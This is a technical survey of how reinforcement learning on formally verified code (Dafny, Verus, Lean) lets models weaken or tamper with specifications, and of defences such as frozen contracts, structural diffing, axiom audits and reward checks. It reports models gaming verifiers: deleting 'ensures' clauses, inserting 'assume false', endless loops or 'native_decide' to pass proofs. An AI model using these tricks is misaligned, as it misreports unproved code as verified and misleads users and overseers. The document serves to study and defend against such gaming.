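# Keeping specifications sound while training models to write verified code: defences and audits

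## What a specification is and how training can degrade it

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do. A test tries a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. Few programs outside areas such as kernels, compilers and cryptography have such proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) attributes this to the expert labour that proofs require.

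Language models may change that. They can write both code and proofs, and because the checking is automatic, developers can train them by rewarding output that the checker accepts. But the checker compares the code only with the specification. A specification that rules out very little is easy to satisfy, so this training can push a model towards writing such specifications, or programs that exploit gaps in them.

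### One method and its contract

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The method below is adapted from the running example in *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It takes an array of natural numbers and returns the largest, or -1 if the array is empty.

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
  ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]
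  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
  m := a[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant m in a[..]
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which state what must be true of the output: an empty array gives -1, a non-empty array gives one of its own elements, and no element exceeds the result. A *precondition*, marked `requires`, states what must be true of the input when the method is called. Max has none, so it must meet its postconditions for every array. Preconditions and postconditions together form the specification, or contract. The executable code in the body is the implementation.

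The `invariant` lines are *proof annotations*, which belong to neither the code nor the contract but help the checker connect the two. Dafny cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so it needs a statement that holds on entering the loop and after every pass. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the array, so the last invariant becomes the last postcondition. Assertions and lemmas serve a similar purpose elsewhere in a program.

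A *verifier* is a program that checks whether code meets its specification. Dafny's verifier translates code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Verus does much the same for Rust. Lean is a proof assistant, in which a person or a model writes out the proof more fully. *Proof success* means that the verifier accepts the code against the specification it was given.

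When code calls a method, Dafny verifies that code using only the method's contract, not its body. The official guide to Dafny illustrates this with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A caller that passes in 3 cannot prove that it gets 3 back, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same contract.

### What the verifier leaves unchecked

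It helps to think of programs and specifications as sets. Write ⟦P⟧ for all the input-output pairs (x, y) that a program can produce, and ⟦S⟧ for all the pairs that its specification admits. A specification admits a pair when Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) is true, that is, when the output is acceptable or the input falls outside the precondition. Huang and colleagues then define two properties:

- **Soundness**, ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧: the specification covers everything the code does.
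- **Completeness**, ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧: the specification admits nothing else.

A verifier establishes only soundness. If we delete the first two postconditions of Max, the method still verifies without warning, although ⟦S⟧ now contains the pair ([3,1,4,1,5], 100). A specification that admits wrong behaviour in this way is *weak*, and *specification strength* measures how much behaviour a specification rules out. Because of the arrow in the definition, a specification admits every output on inputs where the precondition is false, so a more demanding precondition makes the specification as a whole weaker.

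Papers differ in what they mean by "sound" and "complete". *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses them nearly the other way round. It calls a specification sound if everything the specification accepts is correct, so a weak specification is unsound. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies both words to the verifier. A verifier such as Dafny's is sound because code that passes does satisfy its specification, and incomplete because the solver sometimes fails to prove correct code.

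Huang and colleagues also measure a specification against the code, not against what the person asking for the program wanted. If Max contained a bug, a sound and complete specification would describe the bug exactly. A *faithful* specification matches what that person wanted, which neither soundness nor completeness guarantees.

### How a contract goes wrong

The crudest failure is the *vacuous* specification, which allows every output or no input. If `ensures true` replaces the three postconditions of Max, any body that terminates without a runtime error will pass. Dafny still proves that the loop ends and that the code never reads outside the array, but it proves nothing about the maximum. A precondition of `requires false` is also vacuous. No caller can satisfy it, so the method is not required to do anything.

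Preconditions can also exclude only the hard inputs. Adding `requires a.Length > 0` to Max rules out the empty array, which is harmless unless someone meant to pass one. With `requires a.Length == 1`, the single statement `m := a[0];` satisfies all three original postconditions, which look as strong as before even though the method no longer has to search for the maximum.

More often the postcondition is sensible but leaves something out. Suppose the contract keeps only the clause that no element exceeds the result. The maximum satisfies this clause, but so does any larger number. A method that returns the sum of the array would pass, because a sum of natural numbers is never smaller than any one of them. Even experts miss such gaps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny contract, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required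 every element of the result to appear in both inputs and no element to appear twice, so a method that always returns the empty list would satisfy it.

A contract can also be too strict. *Overspecification* means excluding acceptable behaviour, often by restating one particular implementation. For example, the clause in Max about returning -1 for an empty array correctly describes the code, and the contract would be incomplete without it. But if the request was just "return the largest element", and nobody had thought about empty arrays, a program that returns 0 for them is equally acceptable. The clause rejects that program only because one programmer picked -1. The same problem can arise in a variant that returns the position of the maximum. For [3,5,5], positions 1 and 2 are both right, counting from zero, but a contract copied from a left-to-right loop might allow only position 1. A specification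 can therefore become less faithful as it becomes more complete relative to its code.

Finally, a contract may be precise but describe the wrong task. Reversing one comparison in Max, so that `a[k] <= m` becomes `m <= a[k]`, gives an exact contract for the minimum of a non-empty array. Code that computes the minimum, and returns -1 for the empty array as before, will verify against it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the request was to remove the first element of an array and the contract specified removing the last. Its test set contains 182 Dafny items with deliberate mismatches between request and contract, some mild and some gross, and all of them verify.

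Degrading a specification is different from cheating on the proof. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proving it. If a method ends with `assume false`, every postcondition verifies, because anything follows from a contradiction. The annotation `{:verify false}` turns checking off altogether. Less obvious assumptions are just as dangerous. OpenJML's *Assume Statements*, a tutorial page for a Java verifier, has a search method that verifies only because it assumes the array contains the value sought, which may not be true. *Spec-Harness* (2026) raises the possibility that a model asked to write a contract for existing code may quietly change the code to fit the contract. These tricks are visible in the text, so a trainer can search for banned constructs or compare the code with the original. But inspecting the proof doesn't reveal a degraded contract, because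 the proof is genuine.

### Why weak contracts win in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model under training, called the *policy*, receives a task and produces an answer, a reward function scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in several of the Dafny experiments, scores answers against their siblings. For each task the policy samples a group of answers, and each answer i with reward rᵢ receives an *advantage*:

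Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Huang and colleagues sample eight answers per task, as does Tan in a first run. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) sample four in *Re:Form*.

Suppose the task is to write a contract and proof annotations for the body of Max, and the reward is 1 for proof success and 0 otherwise. Of eight answers, two contain only the weak clause that no element exceeds the result. That clause needs simple invariants, and both answers verify. The other six state the full contract. One verifies, but five omit the invariant `m in a[..]`, without which Dafny cannot prove that the result is an element of the array. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure one of −0.77. The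 advantages sum to +2.58 for the weak contract and −2.58 for the full contract, which was the right answer.

This can happen without the policy aiming for weak contracts. Each extra clause is one more thing to prove, and the reward falls when a proof fails but does not rise with the number of clauses. Partial credit alone does not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues give 0.05 for an answer from which they can extract code, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. If the reward stopped there, `ensures true` would score 0.50, while an ambitious contract that narrowly failed to verify would score 0.20.

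Weak contracts are harder for training to undo than to produce. Once all eight answers verify with weak contracts, they earn equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and proof success no longer changes the policy. A stronger contract that appeared by chance and verified would earn the same reward as the other answers.

Weak answers are already fairly common in untrained models, so training has plenty to select from. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) reports a test in which untrained models inserted assertions into correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's assertions scored 0.89 for executable syntax and 0.63 for holding on correct runs, but only 0.26 for rejecting buggy variants. Writing assertions inside a program is closely related to writing contracts, though not the same task. When Yan and colleagues rewarded only syntax and proof success, they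 saw the predicted effect, with their model leaving out clauses it could not prove.

### Who writes the specification

How a specification can degrade depends on where it comes from. In one setting, the task includes the specification, and the policy writes the code and the proof annotations. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) surveys benchmarks for verified code and reports that most work this way. As long as the policy cannot edit the specification, training cannot weaken it, but training can teach the policy to find existing weaknesses, as happened in Tan's first Dafny run. Having humans write the specifications is only partial protection. Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with human-written specifications, and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 entries. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding.

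In the other setting, the model writes the specification itself, and the risks depend heavily on whether the code is fixed. Huang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both give the model finished code and ask for a contract. The verifier then checks the contract against that code, so a contract for the minimum will fail on code that computes the maximum. The contract can still be too weak, or overspecified in a way that happens to agree with the code. When the model writes both code and contract from a description in English, the verifier has no fixed code to check the contract against. Both can then shift to the same wrong task, and the proof will still succeed.

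This last arrangement is closest to what a user actually wants, but no check alone can settle whether the specification matches the user's intent. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]; another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. Each reading has an exact postcondition and code that provably meets it. Because the request is informal, a proof cannot show which reading the user meant, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

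Checks can still provide evidence of whether a specification matches the user's request. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification faithful when it accepts exactly the input-output pairs that the informal request allows. That set isn't written down anywhere, so they approximate it with test cases from programming contests, including inputs that human competitors devised to break one another's solutions. In May 2026 the best of six models they tested passed on 77.8% of 581 tasks. But tests can only sample what the user meant, and a reference specification captures only one reading of it. Sosso and colleagues found 13 further entries in the CLEVER benchmark whose descriptions supported a different reading from the reference, so the scoring rejected a defensible answer.

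## Separating the specification writer from the prover

A model that writes a contract and must then prove code against it can succeed more easily by writing an easier contract. An obvious response is to split the work between a *writer*, which produces the specification, and a *prover*, which produces the code and proof annotations. How much this helps depends on what still passes between them.

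The update rule shows where the pressure comes from. Let x be the request, s the specification and p the code with its annotations. If a single policy πθ writes both in one answer, and that answer has advantage A, training moves the weights θ in the direction

A · ∇θ [ log πθ(s | x) + log πθ(p | x, s) ]

where ∇θ stands for the change in weights that raises the bracket fastest. Proof success determines A, and A multiplies the log-probability of the specification as well as that of the proof.

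Some specification writers formalise a person's request, while others invent exercises for the prover, a scheme known as *self-play*. An invented exercise can be trivial or useless, but it can't be unfaithful because there is no request for it to match. Most of the training experiments below use self-play, so they provide limited evidence about contracts written for users.

### Four degrees of separation

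At one extreme, *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a system in which a single model writes C code and its contract together. When a proof fails, a repair loop revises either the contract alone or both the contract and the code. The system doesn't train the model, but it still feeds failed proofs back to it, and the model can make a failure disappear by deleting the clause that caused it. The system therefore compares the contract with the requirements after the proof succeeds.

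*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) also does not separate the two roles. Many Claude Code agents worked in parallel on verifying xv6, a small operating system kernel, and each could edit specifications as well as proofs. This is less risky for contracts in the middle of a large system, because they have callers whose proofs fail if a contract is too weak for them. The contracts at the outer edge have no callers inside the proof, so a person needs to check them.

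The next step is to use one model in two roles, with a separate prompt and context for each. The specification can now have its own reward, so log πθ(s | x) no longer has to be weighted by proof success. But the two roles still share weights, so updates that improve proving also change how the model writes specifications. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), where one model both poses and solves optimisation problems, describes this transfer as a major advantage, because practice in solving helps the model pose valid problems. Training on proofs could also make the model favour specifications that are easy to prove.

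With two sets of weights, an update to the prover leaves the writer alone, and only the writer's own reward can change it. That reward often brings proof difficulty back in. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common choice in self-play is to pay the writer 1 − s̄ when 0 < s̄ < 1, and nothing otherwise, where s̄ is the share of the prover's attempts that succeed. This looks like a reward for hard statements. However, if each of k attempts succeeds with probability q, the expected payment is

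(1 − q) − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the prover gets eight attempts, the writer's average reward is 0.63 for a statement that the prover proves 20% of the time and 0.07 for one that it proves 1% of the time. The reward peaks at a success rate of about 26%. A writer whose contracts are too hard for the current prover can therefore raise its reward by dropping clauses, even though it isn't rewarded for proof success as such.

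Finally, a person or a fixed model can write the specifications, so that training never changes the writer. Keeping only specifications with a proof can still favour weak ones. Suppose a frozen model writes a weak specification 20% of the time and a full one 80% of the time, and the prover succeeds on 90% of the weak specifications and 20% of the full ones. Of the specifications the pipeline keeps, 53% are weak. The result is the same if the writer supplies a new specification whenever a proof fails.

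People are subject to a milder version of this, since a prover's repeated failures give them a reason to relax the contract. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), on verifying part of a compression library, sensibly prevents its proving agents from editing specifications. An agent that finds a goal unprovable must diagnose the cause and propose one fix without applying it, and a human reviews every change to a specification.

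| Who writes the specification | What still reaches the writer from the proof search | How an easy specification can win |
|---|---|---|
| One model, in the same answer as the proof | Proof reward, shared weights, failed proofs | Proof success directly reinforces it |
| One model in a separate role | Shared weights, plus any reward based on pass rates | Training on proofs changes the writer too |
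| A second model with its own weights | Any reward based on pass rates | Contracts beyond the prover earn nothing |
| A fixed model or a person | Failure reports and the choice of which tasks to keep | Hard contracts drop out, or someone relaxes them |

### Propose, Solve, Verify

The fullest example for verified code is *Propose, Solve, Verify*, from December 2025. Its writer, called the proposer, invents specifications in Verus, and its prover, called the solver, tries to meet them. Training starts from a pool of seed specifications and repeats the following round:

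1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool, and Verus checks each attempt.
2. The trainer keeps at most one verified answer per specification and fine-tunes the solver on these answers, starting each time from the original weights.
3. Each specification gets a difficulty label based on how many of the ten attempts succeeded: *easy* for eight or more, *medium* for two to seven, *hard* for one and *impossible* for none.
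4. The proposer sees twelve labelled specifications, three from each class, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. The requests are spread evenly over the four classes.
5. A filter removes duplicates and malformed specifications, and the rest join the pool.

The solver learns only from accepted answers because Verus sometimes rejects correct code, and a method such as GRPO would penalise the solver for those rejections.

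The main test used 274 specifications translated from Dafny as seeds and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct as the starting solver. On the 78 problems of MBPP-Verified, which were not among the seeds, the trained solver succeeded on 25.25% of single attempts, compared with 10.99% after the same fine-tuning without proposed problems. On HumanEval-Verified, the figures were 16.18% and 10.99%.

Verification accounted for most of the gain. When the solver trained on all its answers, verified or not, the MBPP result fell to 11.31%. Showing the proposer the same examples in every round gave 20.28%. Removing the difficulty labels gave 23.03%, a drop too small to be statistically significant on that benchmark. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely. Specifications that the proposer wrote to be easy had a mean pass rate of 0.55, against 0.36 for those meant to be hard.

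The benchmark specifications did not come from the proposer, so weak proposals could not have inflated these scores. The proposer's own specifications evidently made good exercises, but the experiments did not measure whether they were good specifications.

The proposer's weights are fixed and it adapts only through the examples in its prompt, so no gradient rewards it for weakening a contract. But the prompt also tells it to adjust the difficulty of problems that are too easy or too hard, and deleting a clause is a natural way to make a contract easier. If its prompt included the full contract for Max, labelled *hard*, the proposer could remove the requirement that the result be an element of the array. The weaker contract might then appear in a later prompt as an example of an easy problem. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each difficulty class limits this drift, because easy examples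 can't crowd out the others.

Selection also affects what the solver learns from. A specification contributes to training only if at least one of the ten attempts verifies. This is almost certain if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but the probability is only 18% if each has a 2% chance.

The filter does not correct for this. It gives each specification a dummy body containing `assume(false)` and an attribute that makes Verus trust the body without checking it, according to the paper's Appendix D. Verus can then report syntax and type errors, which is useful because only 47.7% of the unique proposals were valid. But the check cannot show that a specification is logically consistent, although the appendix describes it as doing so. Postconditions of `true` and `false` would both pass, even though no returned value can satisfy `false`. Failed proofs should later keep the contradictory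 `false` specification out of the training data, but the vacuous `true` one would be labelled easy and kept.

The method does not test faithfulness, because the proposer writes specifications without a request in English to compare them with. Anyone adapting the method to users' requests would have to add that comparison.

### What happens when the writer is trained

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave the writer its own weights and trained them, which *Propose, Solve, Verify* avoided. The task was to prove mathematical theorems in Lean. The writer received a theorem that the prover had not yet solved and produced a related, simpler statement. The writer's reward combined the prover's solve rate, with hard but solvable statements earning most, and a score for relevance and clarity from a third model, the Guide. All three models started from the same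 base model, and the Guide stayed frozen during self-play.

Without the Guide's score, the writer drifted towards convoluted statements rather than trivial ones. Over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", against fewer than 10% in the original problem set, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The prover solved plenty of these statements, but they did little to help it with the real targets. Training therefore pushes the writer towards whatever earns reward, and difficulty is no better a proxy for quality than ease. Freezing the writer prevented this collapse, but the prover soon learned all it could from the fixed writer and solved fewer target theorems than it did even with a writer trained without the Guide. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports the same saturation in ordinary mathematics problems.

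That drawback matters when the writer invents exercises, but much less when it formalises requests, because new requests come from people and the writer doesn't have to keep pace with the prover.

A filter on which tasks enter training can matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used one model with two prompts to invent Python programs and predict their output. When only programs that ran and gave the same output twice were admitted, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 under each of three reward schemes. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 0.01 under all four schemes tested, including one that checked answers against the true output. The task involved no specifications, and a program's output is far easier to check than a contract's meaning. Still, the result suggests that a trainer who relies on separation should also test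 each specification before the prover trains on it.

### What separation leaves in place

A writer with no stake in the proof can still misread the request. If the writer and the prover learned from similar data, they may well favour the same reading of an ambiguous request, such as Lahiri's example about removing duplicates, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the user meant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the general argument. Two models that each miss 10% of errors will both miss the same error 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but the figure approaches 10% if their blind spots coincide.

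*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often two formal specifications of the same task are wrong in the same way. Among HumanEval+ pairs in which both specifications were wrong, 25.23% shared the same wrong meaning when written in the same formal language. Using two deliberately different languages reduced this only to 21.88%. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.07% to 5.72%. Changing the language helps a little, but agreement in about a quarter of the wrong pairs on HumanEval+ is high given how many ways a specification can be wrong. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in whole programs, with clusters of separately written versions failing on exactly the same inputs.

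Proof search doesn't reliably find specification errors either. *AuXSpec* (2026) had a person compare Lean specifications with their English descriptions, without help from a model, and separately tried to prove that each postcondition agreed with an executable version of it. Together, the two methods found errors in 14 problems, but both caught the error in only three. If the postcondition and its executable version are wrong in the same way, the proof can still succeed, and only a comparison with the description can reveal the error.

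### Has anyone compared shared and separate writers?

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a shared writer and a separate writer under otherwise equal conditions and compared the quality of their formal specifications. Two experiments that use tests instead of specifications come closest.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training models to write code and unit tests. In one, a single model wrote both. In the other, a separate model wrote the tests and received a higher reward when the code failed them. Using separate models gave slightly higher average scores on three coding benchmarks at every size: 56.95 against 55.88 with 1.5 billion parameters, 66.15 against 64.67 with 3 billion, and 70.72 against 70.39 with 7 billion.

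The separate test writer could see the code, while the single model had to write tests without seeing it. Wang and colleagues added this restriction because they expected a model that saw its own code to write trivial tests for it. They explain why they expected this collusion but did not test for it. When they also hid the code from the separate test writer, the smallest model's score fell to 55.00, below the single model's 55.88. The separate test writer's advantage may therefore come from seeing the code rather than from having separate weights.

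In another run, they rewarded the separate test writer only for producing valid tests, and it converged on trivial ones. A trivial test that is valid is much like a weak contract that verifies, and giving the test writer its own weights did not prevent trivial tests once the reward favoured them.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared separate contexts with separate models, but did no training. An agent built three small web services and wrote its own tests. A second copy of the same model, with a fresh context, then wrote tests from the specification and added more after seeing the code. The researchers planted 46 faults. The fresh copy's tests caught 11 of them more often than the builder's did, one less often, and the rest equally often. A model from another provider did worse than the fresh copy on 13 faults and better on none.

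This is decent evidence that a fresh context helps even when the weights are identical. It is weak evidence against using a different model, because the study compared only one pair and the other model may have been less capable at this task. The study also couldn't test for shared misreadings, since the builder's code was correct every time. Fresh copies that worked from the specification before seeing the code noticed ambiguities that Sion and April had left in it on purpose, such as whether an empty key was valid, but copies that had the code from the start never raised them. Someone who reads finished code before writing a contract may not notice such ambiguities, because the code already implements one interpretation.

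### Choosing a degree of separation and checking that it holds

The evidence favours giving the specification writer and the prover separate contexts in almost every case, because doing so adds little overhead. Separate weights are worth having if the writer's reward also does not depend on whether the proof succeeds, but they help little otherwise. The following procedure applies these conclusions to a training run.

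1. **Decide what the specifications are for.** If users will rely on them, have a person or a fixed model write them from the request. If they are only exercises, a trained writer is acceptable, provided that something other than the pass rate judges their quality. Yan and colleagues, for instance, pay for specification strength as a separate term.

2. **Write the specification before any code exists.** Give the writer the request and the function's signature, and ask it to list ambiguities. A person should settle these before the prover starts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) goes further and trains its prover on specifications that the prover cannot change.

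3. **Check the weights.** For a fixed writer, compare a checksum of its weights before and after training. If the roles share weights, this check is impossible, so run the writer on the same set of requests at every checkpoint and compare the contracts.

4. **Check the reward.** Take a batch of finished answers, swap the verifier's verdicts at random and recompute the writer's reward. If the reward changes, proof difficulty still reaches the writer. This catches indirect routes too, such as a quality score from a judge that has seen the verdict.

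5. **Check the context.** Insert a unique string into the prover's output and into the verifier's error messages, then search the writer's prompts for it. Search for pass rates and difficulty labels as well. *Propose, Solve, Verify* passes these on by design, but in a run that is meant to exclude them they are a leak.

6. **Take control of retries away from the prover.** The proving loop should not be able to ask for a new specification when a proof fails. Let it submit a diagnosis and one proposed fix to a person, as in the liblzma project, and record whether each approved change makes the contract weaker or stronger. A long run of weaker ones means that proof difficulty is shaping the contracts through the reviewer.

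7. **Compare what enters training with what drops out.** Sample specifications that the prover solved and specifications that it never solved, hide which are which, and have someone grade their strength. If the solved ones are clearly weaker, give the unsolved ones more attempts or rebalance the training set. Do not ask the writer to make them easier.

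## Freezing the specification before the proof search

Having a separate writer produce the contract protects it only until the prover receives it. Provers usually return a whole file containing the contract, the new code and the proof annotations, and the verifier checks whatever contract is in that file, even if the prover has changed it. A *frozen specification* is one that the trainer fixes before the proof search and the prover cannot alter.

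Models alter specifications when they can. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), Di, Chen and colleagues used models to generate 6.9 million verified Verus programs, and found that editing the specification was the most common way the models cheated. In one example, the model deletes the keyword `ensures`, which turns the postconditions below it into preconditions, so the proof can assume what it was supposed to establish. Di and colleagues warn that a model trained on unfiltered answers of this kind will cheat more and more.

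### The procedure

1. Store the specification where the prover cannot write to it, together with every helper function, predicate and type that it mentions.
2. Remove the implementation, run the verifier on what is left, and record the proof obligations that remain open. A proof obligation is a single condition that the verifier has to establish, such as one postcondition or one array index staying in bounds.
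3. Take from the prover only the parts that it is supposed to write, and rebuild the file around the stored specification.
4. Parse the rebuilt file and compare its specification and helpers with the stored ones.
5. Reject any new assumption, axiom or switch that makes the verifier accept a condition without proof.
6. Run the verifier in a sandbox, with the trainer's own settings, and pay for success only if the earlier checks passed.

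If someone later finds a mistake in the contract, they should store a corrected version and start the task again, because a proof against the old version doesn't show that the code meets the new one.

A simple file layout takes care of much of this. Reservoir's *lean eval*, a set of proof tasks on Lean's package index, gives the solver its own files to write in and keeps the statement to prove, the configuration and the build file in separate trusted files. Similarly, in Tan's later Dafny runs, the policy returned its helper definitions and main code as separate fields, and the training environment inserted them into the original template.

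The comparison in step 4 is still needed even with rebuilding, because text inserted into a method body can close the method early and open a new declaration, and a new helper can change what an old clause means. Tan kept the check on the contract after adopting the template.

### Comparing text and comparing structure

The simplest method is to compare text. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of algebra problems in Lean, strips out comments, extracts the definitions and theorems with regular expressions, and requires the original ones to reappear exactly and in the same order. Stripping comments matters because a model could otherwise leave the original contract in a comment and put a weaker one in the code. Tan's first run compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, ignoring differences in whitespace.

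Text comparison rejects harmless edits, such as reordering two independent clauses, which penalises honest work. It can also accept a contract whose meaning has changed. Suppose the only postcondition of Max were `ensures IsMax(m, a)`, where the predicate `IsMax` is defined elsewhere in the file. If the policy rewrites that predicate to return `true`, the clause still matches the original character for character, but it now allows any value of `m`.

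A checker can detect changes to a specification by comparing its parsed structure. Di and colleagues parse the original and returned programs, hash each function's specification from its syntax tree, and compare the hashes function by function. The training method in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, also compares the parsed content of each clause. This kind of comparison allows reformatting the file or reordering independent clauses, but rejects a weakened postcondition, an added precondition, a narrowed type or a deleted termination measure.

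Parsing does not by itself protect the helpers. In their printed algorithm, Di and colleagues hash only "the specification" of each function, without saying whether that includes the body of a helper used in contracts. Ma and colleagues list signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and types among the things they compare, but not helper bodies. This could matter a good deal in their code-generation task. In the main text they say they blank out the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas, but in the appendix they add functions to the list. If the appendix is right, the policy writes the body of any function that the contract relies on, and can therefore determine what the contract means. Anyone adopting the method should store those bodies as part of the specification.

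Lean tools compare compiled declarations instead of source text. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* requires each declaration in the trusted file to reappear with the same name, kind and type, and each definition to have the same body. It makes an exception for definitions that depend on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing part, because the solver has to fill those in. If a complete function g calls an unfinished function f, then g also depends on `sorry`, so the solver may rewrite g too. The documentation suggests making g take the function as an argument instead of calling f directly.

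Comparator, a checker maintained by the organisation that develops Lean, is stricter. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it requires the statement and every declaration the statement depends on to be identical to the trusted copies. In Patel's (2025) forum thread, *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, experienced Lean users warned that such tools sometimes reject correct proofs over trivial differences in syntax. Identical text in two files can even compile to different terms. A trainer who uses such a tool should read a sample of its rejections before penalising them.

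### Assumptions, axioms and switches

Keeping a contract intact does little good if the file makes the verifier accept it without proof. Dafny's `assume` and `{:verify false}` do this, as do Verus' `assume`, `admit` and the attribute `external_body`. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* explains that `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking its body. Programmers need this attribute to call unverified libraries, so banning it outright would reject legitimate files. Di and colleagues and Ma and colleagues instead compare the returned file with the supplied one and reject only the uses that the model added.

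A list of banned constructs covers only the tricks its author knows. Di and colleagues found a model inserting an endless loop just before a function returned. Verus treated everything after the loop as unreachable and accepted the postconditions, although the file contained no suspicious keyword. The Verus developers fixed this by requiring every loop to have a `decreases` clause, which proves that the loop ends.

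A safer rule in Lean is to list the axioms that a proof depends on and reject the proof if it uses any beyond the three standard ones. An unfinished proof then shows up as an extra axiom. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that Lean's own command for listing axioms can miss those that a proof reaches through imported types, so that project ran its own check on all 102,116 constants in its library. Code that runs during compilation can also insert declarations that bypass Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof step.

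The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For the riskiest cases it recommends Comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and checks the statement. Reservoir's page on Comparator adds that the imports and the build file must be trustworthy and that nobody can have compiled the submission beforehand. A training pipeline could easily break these conditions. Even when they hold, the guarantee depends on a person having written the right statement.

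Patel ran SafeVerify on 234 Lean proofs by Claude Opus 4.5 that compiled without gaps, and 31 failed. Most of the failures used `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code for a calculation that the kernel would otherwise check. Many uses were harmless, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, but in one competition problem the model had the computer count every possibility instead of proving the result. Patel had not told the models to avoid the tactic.

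### A reward built on a frozen contract

Once the contract is fixed, the trainer can use it to measure partial progress. Ma and colleagues sort proof obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety conditions such as array bounds, loop invariants and termination. Before training on a task, they count the obligations N_c that it leaves open in each category c. If a submission has e_c failures in that category, its *obligation ratio* is

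Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c, where r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

Both sums run over the categories the task uses. When the policy writes code and proof together, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. When it only adds proof annotations to finished code, invariants have weight 1, postconditions 0.5, and the rest 0.25. A submission that does not compile produces no failed obligations, so Ma and colleagues explicitly set its ratio to 0.

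The counts come from the task, so a policy cannot raise its ratio by adding easy obligations of its own. For example, the invariant `true` is trivial to maintain but earns no credit.

For the annotation task, they also take invariants and assertions from a reference proof and insert each one into the submission as a separate, hidden assertion. If a check were inserted as a loop invariant instead, the verifier could assume it while trying to prove it, making the check easier to pass. When Ma and colleagues tested deliberately empty annotations, these passed most of the checks inserted as invariants, but only about a third as many when the checks were inserted as assertions.

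An integrity audit then compares the specification with the stored copy and searches for unproved assumptions, which they call the proof check. The score is

s = Ω − 1·[audit failed] − 3·[proof check failed] + 2·[verified and intact]

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An episode, in which the policy can take up to 20 turns and submit several times, keeps its best score.

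| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission in the whole episode | −1.5 |
| Failed proof check | −2 or less |

Implementers should be careful with the last bracket of the published formula, which requires only that the program verify and the *proof* be intact. Read literally, it would give an altered specification with a genuine proof a reward between 1 and 2, more than any honest partial attempt can receive. The accompanying text and the logged episodes show that an altered specification also forfeits the bonus.

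Freezing the contract changes the advantages of the eight answers to Max from the first section. Two of them replaced the contract with one weak clause and verified, one proved the full contract, and five left out an invariant. With the contract frozen, the weak answers score 0, the full one scores 3, and the incomplete ones, which prove two of the three postconditions, score 0.67. Each weak answer's advantage falls to −0.90, from +1.29 when proof success was the whole reward. The full answer's advantage is +2.51, and each incomplete answer's is −0.14.

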